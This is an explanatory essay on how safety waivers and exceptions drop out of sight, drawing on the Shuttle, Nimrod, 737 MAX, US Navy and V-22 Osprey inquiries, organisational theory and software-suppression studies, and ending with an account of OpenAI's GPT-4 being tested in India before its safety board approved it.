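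That is a sensible reason for the clear-out, and 500 live waivers are easier to review than 6,000 mixed ones, but cancelling a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make the shuttle safer. The board had counted 3,233 critical items with waivers, whereas NASA tested a little over 116 hardware modifications on its two return flights. One modification can remove the need for many waivers, and some redesigns were older, but most of the reduction must have come from correcting the records. The SpaceRef statement also mentioned waivers that duplicated "other risk acceptance paperwork", and the risk did not change when NASA cancelled those.

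The total also didn't show how serious the remaining waivers were. When Kelly wrote in June 2005, NASA couldn't immediately say how many of the 500 or so concerned the most critical systems. A member of the Columbia board had told TIME in 2003 that the stack of waivers was "pretty deep" but that many of them were legitimate.

A register of waivers also cannot include hazards that engineers have yet to discover. When Discovery launched in July 2005, after the waiver list had been cut, its external tank shed several unexpectedly large pieces of foam, though at a point in the ascent when they posed little risk to the orbiter. NASA concluded that one of the losses most likely came from a previously unrecognised failure mechanism, related to changes in pressure and temperature as crews filled the tank. It removed that section of foam before the next flight.

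### Would a clean list have exposed the foam?

The foam that destroyed Columbia was a different case, because NASA had known for 22 years that foam came off the tank and struck the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had gradually come to treat the strikes as a "maintenance" issue, meaning damage to repair after landing. According to the board, they kept flying because they had classed foam this way and accepted that it did not threaten the flight, not because anyone had weighed each new strike in a waiver request. Much the same reason kept engineers from taking the engine pins to senior managers.

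NASA's files still recorded part of the danger. The orbiter's heat protection was on the Critical Items List, and hazard report 37 covered debris strikes. The board called this report "ineffectual as a decision aid" and found that many of NASA's other hazard reports relied on phrases such as "believed", or accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it. The problem database was missing many foam strikes because staff entered only those that managers had declared to be in-flight anomalies, so anyone looking there for a trend would have seen only part of it.

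In October 2002, on flight STS-112, foam came off the tank near the struts that joined it to the orbiter's nose and hit one of the boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, managers discussed the strike and repeated earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged the weak argument for launching. STS-113 flew safely. Nobody mentioned the strike at the review for Columbia's last flight, and leaving it out may not have broken NASA's rules. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning from the STS-113 review and called it "lousy" in an email.

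A clean waiver list would probably not have exposed the problem. It might have led a careful reader to the entry for the heat protection and from there to hazard report 37, but that reader would have found an old acceptance of the risk and no history of the strikes. With fewer obsolete waivers, managers might have had more time for foam, but the people at the STS-113 review already knew about the latest strike and accepted it anyway. A complete record of strikes would have given a sceptic better evidence, but the sceptic would also have needed the power to demand an answer. The board wrote that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test how much of an impact the wing's leading edge could withstand, as the board itself did after the accident.

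## Has the same happened in aircraft and naval programmes?

Official inquiries have found similar failures in a British patrol aircraft, an American airliner, a group of US Navy ships and a military aircraft that can fly like a helicopter or a plane. Few of the exceptions involved went through anything like NASA's waiver process. One manufacturer left its hazard analysis unfinished and another put off a repair, and the aircraft kept flying.

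### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He thought the most likely cause was fuel that escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot air duct.

The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the Nimrod, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that engineers had found the aircraft's serious hazards and dealt with them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, and the ministry's Nimrod project team finished it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

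BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The percentages cannot simply be added, because some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a fire around the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task, and the review found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open.

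The customer could have found out, because BAE's reports listed the open hazards. Haddon-Cave later criticised the project team for not reading them carefully and QinetiQ for supporting the work without checking it. The project team reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable", so a later reader would have seen a settled risk instead of an unanswered question. The team also had a recent warning, since a duct of this kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

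The ministry apologised, and Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed its acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE at first replied that nobody would ever determine the cause of the accident with certainty. This was a fair point, since most of the wreckage had disappeared before investigators could study it, but the safety case was incomplete whatever started the fire. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failing to follow its own procedures.

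### The 737 MAX alert

The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose that measures angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, an "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing had first added this alert to an earlier 737 at a customer's request, and no safety regulation required it. But it was part of the design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved. Dan Elwell, the agency's acting head, explained in 2019 that all features of an approved design are mandatory on each aircraft built to it, "whether or not they are required for safety".

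On most MAX aircraft the alert did not work. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing first told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to link the alert to an optional dial, and in November 2014 told it not to. In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault, in which the alert could appear when a sensor was supplying no valid data. Collins fixed that by making the software check for the dial before displaying the alert, which linked the two again. Boeing retested the software and closed the problem report without noticing the side effect.

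Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines started flying the MAX. Its staff decided that the aircraft was safe without the alert and put off the fix until a software update planned for 2020. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, agreed, so Boeing had in effect granted itself an exception for every aircraft without the dial.

There were records of the decision. Boeing had sent Collins a problem report, and the two companies confirmed the delay at a weekly meeting in November. Boeing also noted it on page 231 of a nearly 300-page certification summary. In October one employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". A colleague said the fault was not a safety issue and preferred a routine notice to airlines. Boeing wrote the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 the company produced a manual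 for Lion Air that still described the alert as working.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. By then Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft, roughly 200 of them without a working alert. It did not tell the FAA about this until after the crash. On 6 November it sent airlines a bulletin that listed the alert as a possible sign of bad sensor data, but only on aircraft with the optional dial.

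A replacement sensor with an error of 21 degrees fed false readings to MCAS, an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. The missing alert did not cause the crash. On the aircraft's previous flight, other warnings had appeared and the crew had kept control, but the captain's maintenance entry left out important details. A working alert might have pointed the mechanics to the sensor that night. Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had made the pilots less aware of what was going wrong. Boeing maintained that the alert was supplementary and required no particular action by the crew. Review boards at Boeing and the FAA later agreed that its absence was not unsafe.

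Boeing's engineers may therefore have been right about the risk in 2017, but the FAA and the airlines had no chance to disagree. The repair also did not need three years, since Boeing sent Collins new software requirements on 14 November 2018 and the FAA certified the update on 25 February 2019.

In May 2019, after press reports about the fault, Boeing publicly blamed the supplier's software and said its senior leaders had not known. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress that October, "We made a mistake." John Hamilton, the airliner division's chief engineer, said he was not sure why Boeing had not told its customers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure knew of no penalty the FAA had imposed over the alert when it published its findings.

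### Expired certificates on ships in Japan

US Navy crews are supposed to hold current certificates in areas such as seamanship and undersea warfare. When a certificate lapsed, the Navy could keep the ship at sea under a risk mitigation plan, which set out how the crew would manage until it could retrain. These plans worked much like waivers with compensating measures.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in May 2015 that the Navy's cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no training periods in their schedules. By June 2017, GAO reported, 37 per cent of their crews' warfare certificates had expired, more than five times the share in 2015. CNN (2017) obtained a GAO analysis showing that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. The most common explanation was that the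 ships were too busy.

Two destroyers from this group had fatal collisions that summer. The USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship in June, killing seven sailors, and the USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in August, killing ten.

The Navy had kept track of the certificates, since GAO could count them from the Navy's data, but it had not assessed the combined effect of the gaps. In 2015, GAO warned that the Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas since 2006 without comprehensively assessing the risks. Officers could approve a sensible plan for each ship while the people deciding where to base ships, and how heavily to use them, had no overall picture of the gaps.

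According to CNN, the Navy had planned to put training time into the schedules of ships based overseas but had not done so by September 2017. Its review of the collisions, published that November, concluded that the risks had built up gradually, until people on the ships and at headquarters no longer recognised that their system for judging readiness had stopped working.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey has rotors that tilt, so it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like a plane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy had 429 of them in June 2025. Four fatal accidents since 2022 had killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

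The programme office has to assess each hazard and then either reduce the risk or have it formally accepted. A rating of "I-D" means a failure could be catastrophic and engineers expect it at least once in every million flight hours. Certifiers would require a far lower rate for almost any new aircraft, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service that reported on a review of the Osprey by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). The Osprey had 12 unresolved I-D risks, more than any other aircraft in the Navy's fleet.

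Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony for GAO, that 34 of the 79 risk assessments the programme office had identified since 2010 were still unresolved in June 2025. Six of these covered general dangers such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

One of the serious risks was that impurities in the steel of the rotor gearboxes could start a crack in a gear. The problem dated from 2006, but the programme did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Four months earlier, a gearbox had failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Current found that the same defect had caused ten component failures in flight in the decade before the crash. The manufacturer and the programme office knew about the defect, but pilots lacked information that might have changed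 how they responded to signs of trouble. The accident investigators also found that the office had not passed on its earlier risk assessments of the gearbox.

The programme was slow to deal with a clutch problem too. Engineers first saw the clutch slip and suddenly re-engage in 2010 and rated the risk I-D, but NAVAIR's review found that no effective safeguard against the worst outcome was in place until 2023. The problem caused a fatal Marine Corps crash in June 2022.

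Officials told GAO that the engineering was difficult, funding priorities kept changing and aircraft were hard to spare for upgrades. For example, making the gears from a cleaner steel should cut failures from impurities by 85 per cent, but an internal assessment seen by The Air Current concluded that the risk would still be I-D. Defense One (2025) reported that the gearbox replacements would not be complete until 2034. Until then, the services have to ground the aircraft or accept the risk, and accepting it can be reasonable if the crews know about it.

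Some dangers never received a risk assessment. Osprey units named overstretched maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew among their top safety concerns. The programme office ruled these out of scope because the services were responsible for personnel and training. The effect was similar to reclassification, since the office then had no risk to analyse, reduce or accept.

NAVAIR (2025) replied that its review had reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under established controls, and that the services were carrying out all 32 recommendations. According to a U.S. Marine Corps presentation, the programme had eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, objected to GAO's framing and argued that the aircraft's long-run accident record was near the middle for US military aviation.

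GAO's comparison was less favourable. When it combined the two most serious classes of accident, the Air Force's Osprey had the worst rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of nine years. The Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate substantially. Neither comparison explains why known risks stayed unresolved for nine years. The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026.

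### Which exceptions were out of sight?

Osprey units had reported staffing and training risks, but the programme's risk assessments omitted them. In the Nimrod's record, by contrast, H73 was listed, but BAE had not properly assessed it, so even a careful reader could have learned only that the work was unfinished.

More often, someone had recorded the exception, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Boeing and its supplier both had records of Boeing's decision to postpone the repair, but the FAA, the airlines and the pilots did not know about it. The programme office had studied the Osprey's gears, but its findings did not reach the crews. The Nimrod team had BAE's reports but did not realise how much was still unresolved.

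The Navy knew about the expired certificates and tolerated them, so a better register would have done little for those ships. The Navy needed someone with the power to take ships off the schedule and train the crews. The Osprey's gear risk was also knowingly tolerated from March 2024, when the programme formally accepted it. Whether it stays out of sight depends on what crews learn and whether they can challenge the decision. NAVAIR has since ordered annual reviews of all programme risks and annual briefings for the people who fly the aircraft.

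Deliberate concealment is harder to judge. Haddon-Cave found that BAE knowingly withheld the number of open hazards. The House committee wrote that Boeing "chose to conceal" the fault, but it inferred this from the company's conduct and could not explain why Boeing never sent airlines the notice that some of its staff had wanted to send.

### What accident inquiries cannot show

The Nimrod, 737 MAX, Osprey and main Space Shuttle inquiries all followed fatal accidents. Investigators who start from an accident will find the exceptions that came before it, but not the programmes that had similar exceptions and never lost anyone. Because of this selection problem, inquiries cannot show how often an exception that has dropped out of sight does no harm.

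Finding an exception after an accident is weak evidence that it contributed if most of the fleet had the same one. Neither of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had a working alert, but about 80 per cent of the fleet had the same fault, so two aircraft picked at random would both have had it about 64 per cent of the time. In the Navy's case, eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certificates. Even if both destroyers that collided were among the eight, two ships picked at random would both have been among them about 51 per cent of the time. The exceptions may still have contributed, but investigators have to show how, as the Indonesian team tried to do with the alert.

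Investigators also find more neglected problems when they search harder. The House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. An equally thorough search would probably reveal neglected problems in many aircraft that have never crashed.

The Osprey data give a rough idea of what is missing, because NAVAIR also counted failures that did not end in disaster. Six of the 12 I-D risks had led to 74 events in flight over the life of the programme, of which three were catastrophic and 71 (96 per cent) were not. The other six risks had not yet led to any such event. An inquiry into one of the three catastrophes would have made the risk behind it look much deadlier than the full count does. Three catastrophes are still a lot for risks that the programme had already identified.

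Audits that were not prompted by an accident can partly correct for this. The National Audit Office (2000), which audits British public spending, examined how the Ministry of Defence accepts new equipment from contractors. Only 40 per cent of the items fully met their operational requirements, so exceptions were normal. The ministry made concessions where it thought a shortfall did not affect what the equipment could do, though pressure from the units waiting for it also played a part. It often accepted equipment with conditions about shortfalls, called "provisos", and the auditors found that using these flexibly could bring operational benefits. The 40 per cent figure does not show how many exceptions later dropped out of sight or hurt anyone.

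Comparing whole fleets also helps, because it includes aircraft that have not been investigated after a crash. NAVAIR found that the F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks than the Osprey, but only two of them were rated I-D, compared with 12 of the Osprey's. As with the Shuttle's waivers, the total number is a poor measure of the danger.

GAO's 2015 audit of ships based overseas is the best evidence of this kind. Congress asked for it because the Navy was basing more ships abroad, and the auditors reported the missing training time two years before the collisions, so hindsight cannot have shaped their findings. But one accurate warning does not show how often such warnings are right. To work that out, someone would have to count all similar warnings, including those that no accident followed.

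## Why do exceptions drop out of sight when nobody hides them?

In most of the shuttle, aircraft and naval cases, people lost track of an exception through ordinary office work, such as shortening a report, tidying a list or moving a part into another category. Nobody seems to have tried to hide it. The table lists eight ways people can lose track of an exception, and several can apply to the same one.

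| Route | How it happens | Sign to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written down | People depart from a requirement and nobody files a request | Staff describe a practice that no document mentions | Mulloy said he had waived the launch constraint for Challenger's last flight, but nobody recorded it |
| Split across several systems | Each office records its own part and nobody combines them | Two systems disagree about the same item | Marshall's tracking system still listed a backup seal that the Critical Items List no longer counted |
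| Reclassified | Staff move the item into a category that the requirement does not cover | The label changes but the hardware does not | NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance issue |
| Closed without correction | Someone marks the entry as finished because the paperwork is complete or the list is too long | A closed entry has no repair or test attached | Staff closed the O-ring problem while Thiokol was still looking for a repair |
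| Condensed out of a summary | Each level shortens the report for the next | The summary sounds more confident than the analysis | An 18-page O-ring analysis became one chart, without its warning about cold |
| Renewed without review | The approver signs again, or lets the exception run on, because nothing has gone wrong | The justification never changes | NASA left over a third of the shuttle's critical waivers unreviewed for ten years |
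| Removed by rewriting the requirement | The owner of the rule relaxes it, so the departure no longer counts as one | Exceptions vanish on the day the rule changes | NASA narrowed a reporting rule in 1983, so most O-ring problems no longer had to go to Level II |
| Orphaned when staff leave | The people who knew the reasoning move on | The named owner no longer works there | In the invented valve case, the engineer who knew that the waiver assumed 12 openings a flight retires |

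Unwritten exceptions are hard to find because audits usually start from documents. Hospital staff, for example, often work around awkward software to keep treating patients. According to *Why digital health fails silently*, these workarounds can gradually replace the formal process without the organisation noticing. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of workers who make radioactive medicines, warns that audits can miss the gap between the work people do and the work planners imagine.

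When an organisation rewrites a requirement instead of waiving it, the register correctly shows no exception. A reviewer has to compare the old rule with the new one to see that the standard has dropped while the product has stayed the same. The change may still be sensible, for example if 500 valve openings had always been too many to require.

### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

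A manager deciding on a launch cannot read every test result, so she relies on other people's conclusions. In *Organizations* (1958), a classic work on how organisations make decisions, March and Simon called one result of this "uncertainty absorption". This happens when someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person cannot tell how strong the evidence was and has to trust the sender or ask for the file.

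Suppose an engineer writes that a seal held in nine tests out of ten, all in warm weather. His supervisor reports that "tests support the seal", and the launch board sees a chart marked "seal acceptable". Both summaries are honest, but the board never learns that one test failed or that the tests were all done in warm weather.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers' awareness of risks shrank at each stage of NASA's readiness reviews, either because presentations had to get shorter or because each level had to reach a consensus. Everyone responsible signed the result, which the board thought left nobody accountable in practice. During Columbia's last flight, engineers described their analysis of the foam strike as incomplete and uncertain, but those doubts disappeared when a manager condensed it into a short spoken briefing.

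Every large organisation needs summaries. Uncertainty absorption explains why the people at the top may not know that an argument is weak, but it does not explain why the engineers who do know keep accepting it.

### How a departure becomes normal

In *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations*, Diane Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers and managers came to share a view of the boosters that let them carry on "as if nothing were wrong", although they kept seeing evidence of trouble. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

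Booster damage came to be accepted in small steps. When a booster came back damaged, the group responsible first treated this as an increased risk. The engineers then looked for a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Most of the flights that followed had no damage, which seemed to prove them right. When damage appeared again, they judged it against everything they had already accepted. The Columbia board compared this growing body of experience to an "elastic waistband" because it stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design.

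Vaughan gives three causes. The first is the culture of the work group, whose view of the boosters became NASA's official view as it passed up through the reviews. The second is the "culture of production", in which people take pressure over money and schedules for granted. The third is "structural secrecy", in which specialisation and hierarchy keep information from people even when nobody is keeping a secret. Engineers working on one part rarely see the records for another, and senior managers depend on the group whose work they are supposed to check. PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which summarises her book for people who work on patient safety, describes this as knowledge dispersed into silos.

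Researchers have seen similar behaviour in other fields. In a hospital interview study, *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, one participant recalled a clinician who at first found the rules for obtaining blood oddly loose. The clinician said that after a while you "just accept" that this is how things work. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopter and small-plane pilots, describes crews whose employers told them to take off and see how bad the weather was. When nothing went wrong, the practice could become normal for the whole group.

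The Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support than it looks. She had been asked to join the board's investigation, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### When practice leaves the written rule

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explained the accident by "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from written procedure.

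Each unit adapts general rules to its own work. These changes may be harmless, or even improvements, as long as the units work separately. They become dangerous when the units have to work closely together and each assumes that the others still follow the written rule. In the valve example, the launch crew might shorten the leak check because it takes too long, while the engineers who made the check a condition of the waiver still assume the crew does the full check.

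### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on who knows what. In March and Simon's account, the engineer has doubts that the manager doesn't know about. In Vaughan's, both may know about the damage, but neither finds it alarming. In Snook's, each unit knows about its own shortcuts, but nobody knows how they combine. Fuller reports would help if doubts weren't reaching managers, but would do little if the managers had already come to see the damage as normal.

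Vaughan and Snook also disagree about rules. In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, but the standard of acceptable damage shifted. In Snook's account, the procedure stays the same and people move away from it. Normalisation can therefore leave many signed approvals, while practical drift may leave no record.

One objection to the idea of drift is that it treats the written procedure as correct. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, argues that people follow procedures less closely when the procedures are too strict. PTQ (2026), a trade magazine for the refining industry, goes further and suggests that when operators ignore a procedure, the document has often drifted from how the plant works. In that case, ignoring the procedure can be rational, and enforcing it could make the plant less safe.

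Marshall's unreported launch constraint also counts against Vaughan's claim that NASA's managers broke no rules. Another objection is that a theory about organisations can seem to excuse the people in them. The Columbia board replied that individuals always remain accountable, but that retirements, resignations and transfers would not be enough to solve NASA's problems.

Vaughan and Snook each began with a disaster and worked backwards, so their accounts have the same selection problem as accident inquiries. Experiments partly avoid it because the researchers decide who sees which outcome.

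### Why a near miss can feel like a success

In a near miss, luck helps to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from near misses. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

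In other experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how knowing about near misses affects what people do next. Everyone received information about the chance of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. In one version, students operated a simulated vehicle day by day. They were given estimates of possible wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on how they did. People who knew about the near misses made riskier choices.

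The near misses made people feel safer but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. A waiver approval form that records only a probability could therefore show the same figure year after year while the people signing it became more willing to take the risk.

The missions were imaginary, and the students had less at stake than a launch director would. But the NASA staff rated the manager much as the students did, so inexperience is unlikely to explain that result. The experiments support the part of Vaughan's theory that says safe returns make damage seem acceptable, but they cannot show how much this effect contributed to any real accident.

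A survey of agricultural students in Ireland suggests the opposite. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, 106 students reported a near miss on a farm in the previous year. Between 78 and 91 per cent of them perceived a high level of danger, depending on the type of risk, and near misses were associated with higher perceived risk overall. The survey did not replicate the experiments and could not show cause and effect, and cautious students may be more likely to notice or remember a narrow escape. A near miss may also make people more careful when it frightens them, but less careful when they take it as proof that the equipment can cope, as NASA's engineers mostly did with O-ring damage.

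In gambling research, the "near-miss effect" is the idea that almost winning keeps people playing. Yong found no good evidence for it in experiments with simplified slot machines, but that result does not apply to how managers judge a lucky escape.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

Managers could reasonably take some comfort from safe flights, since a very dangerous vehicle would probably have failed sooner, but it is a mistake to take too much comfort from a short record.

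Suppose that every flight has the same chance of loss, *p*, and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of completing *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shuttle had made 24 flights before Challenger's last launch. To find the highest loss rate compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance of 24 safe flights at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

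A vehicle with a loss rate of about 12 per cent would therefore complete 24 flights safely about one time in 20. The 12 per cent is an upper limit on the loss rate, not an estimate of it, and the record fits a rate of 1 per cent even better. Dividing 3 by the number of safe flights gives a quick approximation of the limit, here 12.5 per cent.

| Flights in a row without a loss | Highest loss rate still compatible at 95 per cent confidence |
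|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 24 | 11.7 per cent |
| 87 | 3.4 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

According to the Columbia board, Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th launch, and 87 missions without a major incident followed. Columbia was lost on the 113th flight, so the loss rate was two in 113, or about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 65 per cent, so NASA's record before the Challenger accident was what one would expect from a vehicle that dangerous.

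The calculation also assumes that the flights were alike, but they differed in temperature. The coldest flight before Challenger was at 53°F. One safe flight at that temperature is compatible with a loss rate of up to 95 per cent in similar cold, and NASA had no flights in the colder weather forecast for Challenger. An exception can have a long record of success and still be almost untested in the conditions of the next launch.

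Damage is more informative than the absence of disasters, because damage happens more often than disasters do. While ring damage in the shuttle's nozzle joints was becoming far more common, anyone counting only losses would have seen none.

### Counting forgotten exceptions in software

Researchers can roughly count forgotten exceptions in software, because programmers leave exceptions in the code and the project's history records every change. The count includes harmless exceptions.

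Many programmers use a static analyser, a tool that checks code for possible faults without running it. If they disagree with a warning or don't want to deal with it yet, they can add a comment, called a suppression, that stops the tool from reporting it. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every six files.

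They then studied ten of the projects in detail. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions, 952 (50.8 per cent) no longer suppressed anything. In some cases, programmers had fixed the code and left the comment behind. In 99 others, the makers of the tool had renamed a warning, so the old comments no longer matched it. The number of suppressions generally grew over time. Many disappeared within a year, but some had lasted for more than eight years.

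Useless suppressions are mostly clutter, but a suppression that covers a whole file can also hide warnings about problems that nobody had considered when a programmer added it. In one file, a suppression that originally covered three warnings later covered 56 more. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues confirmed 59 cases (about 4 per cent) in which a suppression had probably silenced new warnings by accident. In 36 of the 59, one person edited the file when the suppression was added and another when the new warnings appeared. A blanket waiver could likewise cover a problem in a later project that the original approvers never considered.

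Programmers also leave comments that admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) tracked such comments in 477 projects. The median comment survived for 553 days in software built around large language models, 401 days in other machine-learning software and 776 days in ordinary software. Programmers eventually removed about half of the comments.

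Earlier studies differ too much for a single number to describe how long people take to return to an exception. *Wait For It* (2019) cites one in which the median lifetime of the comments was between 18 and 172 days, and programmers removed most of them, often ones they had written themselves. In another, programmers made more than 1,000 changes to the code, on average, before anyone fixed a shortcut.

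The 2026 study's claim that programmers removed fewer than 5 per cent of the first shortcuts in each file would suggest that early compromises become permanent, but the figure is not safe to rely on. The study's figures for ordinary software imply that about 6,500 shortcuts of all kinds remained, yet also that about 9,900 first shortcuts remained, so the two counts must have measured different things. Selvanayagam and colleagues also found that 44 per cent of the comments they checked by hand did not admit to a shortcut, and some of their projects were too young for long lifetimes to show.

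The software evidence gives only limited support to the idea that exceptions last longer once their author has gone. *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021) found that shortcuts survived for about as long when other people fixed them as when their authors did. But this comparison includes only shortcuts that somebody fixed, so we can learn little from it about shortcuts that everyone forgot, which matter most here.

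### How far the software results carry over

The percentages do not apply to safety waivers. Most suppressions concern small matters, and only 0.5 per cent of those in the 46 Python projects involved a security weakness. False alarms were the most common reason for suppressing a warning in Hu and colleagues' sample. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java tools, also found warnings in test code that programmers could not usefully act on. An engineer who waives a test on a fuel valve has more reason to remember the waiver, and usually has to persuade somebody else to approve it.

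On the other hand, a programmer who opens a file can see the suppression in it, while a launch manager may have no reason to open the database that contains a waiver. Software tools can also detect suppressions that no longer have any effect, and a Java compiler change discussed by Joelsson (2025), in *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, would warn programmers about them. No comparable program can redo the engineering judgement behind a valve waiver. Safety exceptions could therefore be easier or harder to forget than software ones.

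Exceptions were forgotten in a similar way in software and spaceflight. People added them when they needed them and had little reason to go back and remove them. Hu and colleagues examined 23 changes in which programmers had removed suppressions. Nine removals were side effects of other work, eight involved suppressions that had already become useless, and programmers had fixed the underlying problem in only five. When NASA cleared out its waivers after Columbia, it found similar leftovers, including waivers for parts that no longer flew.

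### Telling innocent loss from motivated loss

A loss of information is innocent if nobody meant to keep it from the decision-makers, and motivated if someone dropped it because it was unwelcome. The line is not sharp, because people can believe what suits them without planning to deceive anyone. The Columbia board found that before both shuttle accidents, managers had concentrated on information that supported the result they expected or wanted. Targets can have a similar effect, as Marshall's push to close old problems may have done.

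Vaughan's research shows how to test a suspicion of misconduct. She initially expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she chose the three most controversial alleged violations and compared them with NASA's written procedures. She concluded that the managers had acted within the rules, and abandoned her original theory. The test requires using the rules as they stood at the time and finding out how the people involved understood them. It can clear someone of breaking a particular rule, but someone who follows every rule can still choose words that keep a superior from asking questions.

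A stronger sign of motive is that people told each other something different from what they told those with the authority to decide. If a team wrote in private messages that a test had failed but reported to the board that it was "substantially complete", brevity is an unlikely explanation for the wording. Brevity is more plausible if the team used the same vague phrase everywhere.

Careless record-keeping should sometimes make a product look worse than it is, for example by leaving a repaired fault open. If every mistake makes the product look better, a motive becomes more likely. This is not proof, because people who summarise honestly also tend to drop doubts before conclusions. A reviewer could check whether the same people also shortened reassuring evidence, or whether many problems were marked closed just before a launch review and reappeared soon afterwards.

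People's response when someone points out the omission may be the best evidence of whether it was accidental. A manager who left out a caveat by accident has little reason to resist putting it back. If he refuses, or sends a corrected version only to colleagues who already know about the caveat, an accident becomes much harder to believe.

These tests need records that investigators rarely get. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, because a presidential commission had the power to demand the files and later placed its evidence in the National Archives. Without such access, the absence of an incriminating message is weak evidence of innocence, since people who wanted to keep something quiet may never have written it down.

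## What exceptions have AI companies made to their own safety steps?

Outsiders know much less about AI companies than Vaughan could find out about NASA. Their evidence is sworn testimony from a lawsuit, a few admissions by the companies, and allegations from people who compare a company's published rules with its published reports. In several cases, the company denies making an exception.

### GPT-4 in India

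OpenAI has a Deployment Safety Board that approves the release of models above a certain level of capability. In 2022, OpenAI's partner Microsoft tested GPT-4, which was not yet public, in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved the model.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly advanced AI, testified about the episode in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The article does not identify who at either company authorised the launch.

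OpenAI's nonprofit board, which oversaw the business, learned by chance of what an employee called "the breach" in India. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, the employee asked the director Tasha McCauley if she knew about it as McCauley was leaving a meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

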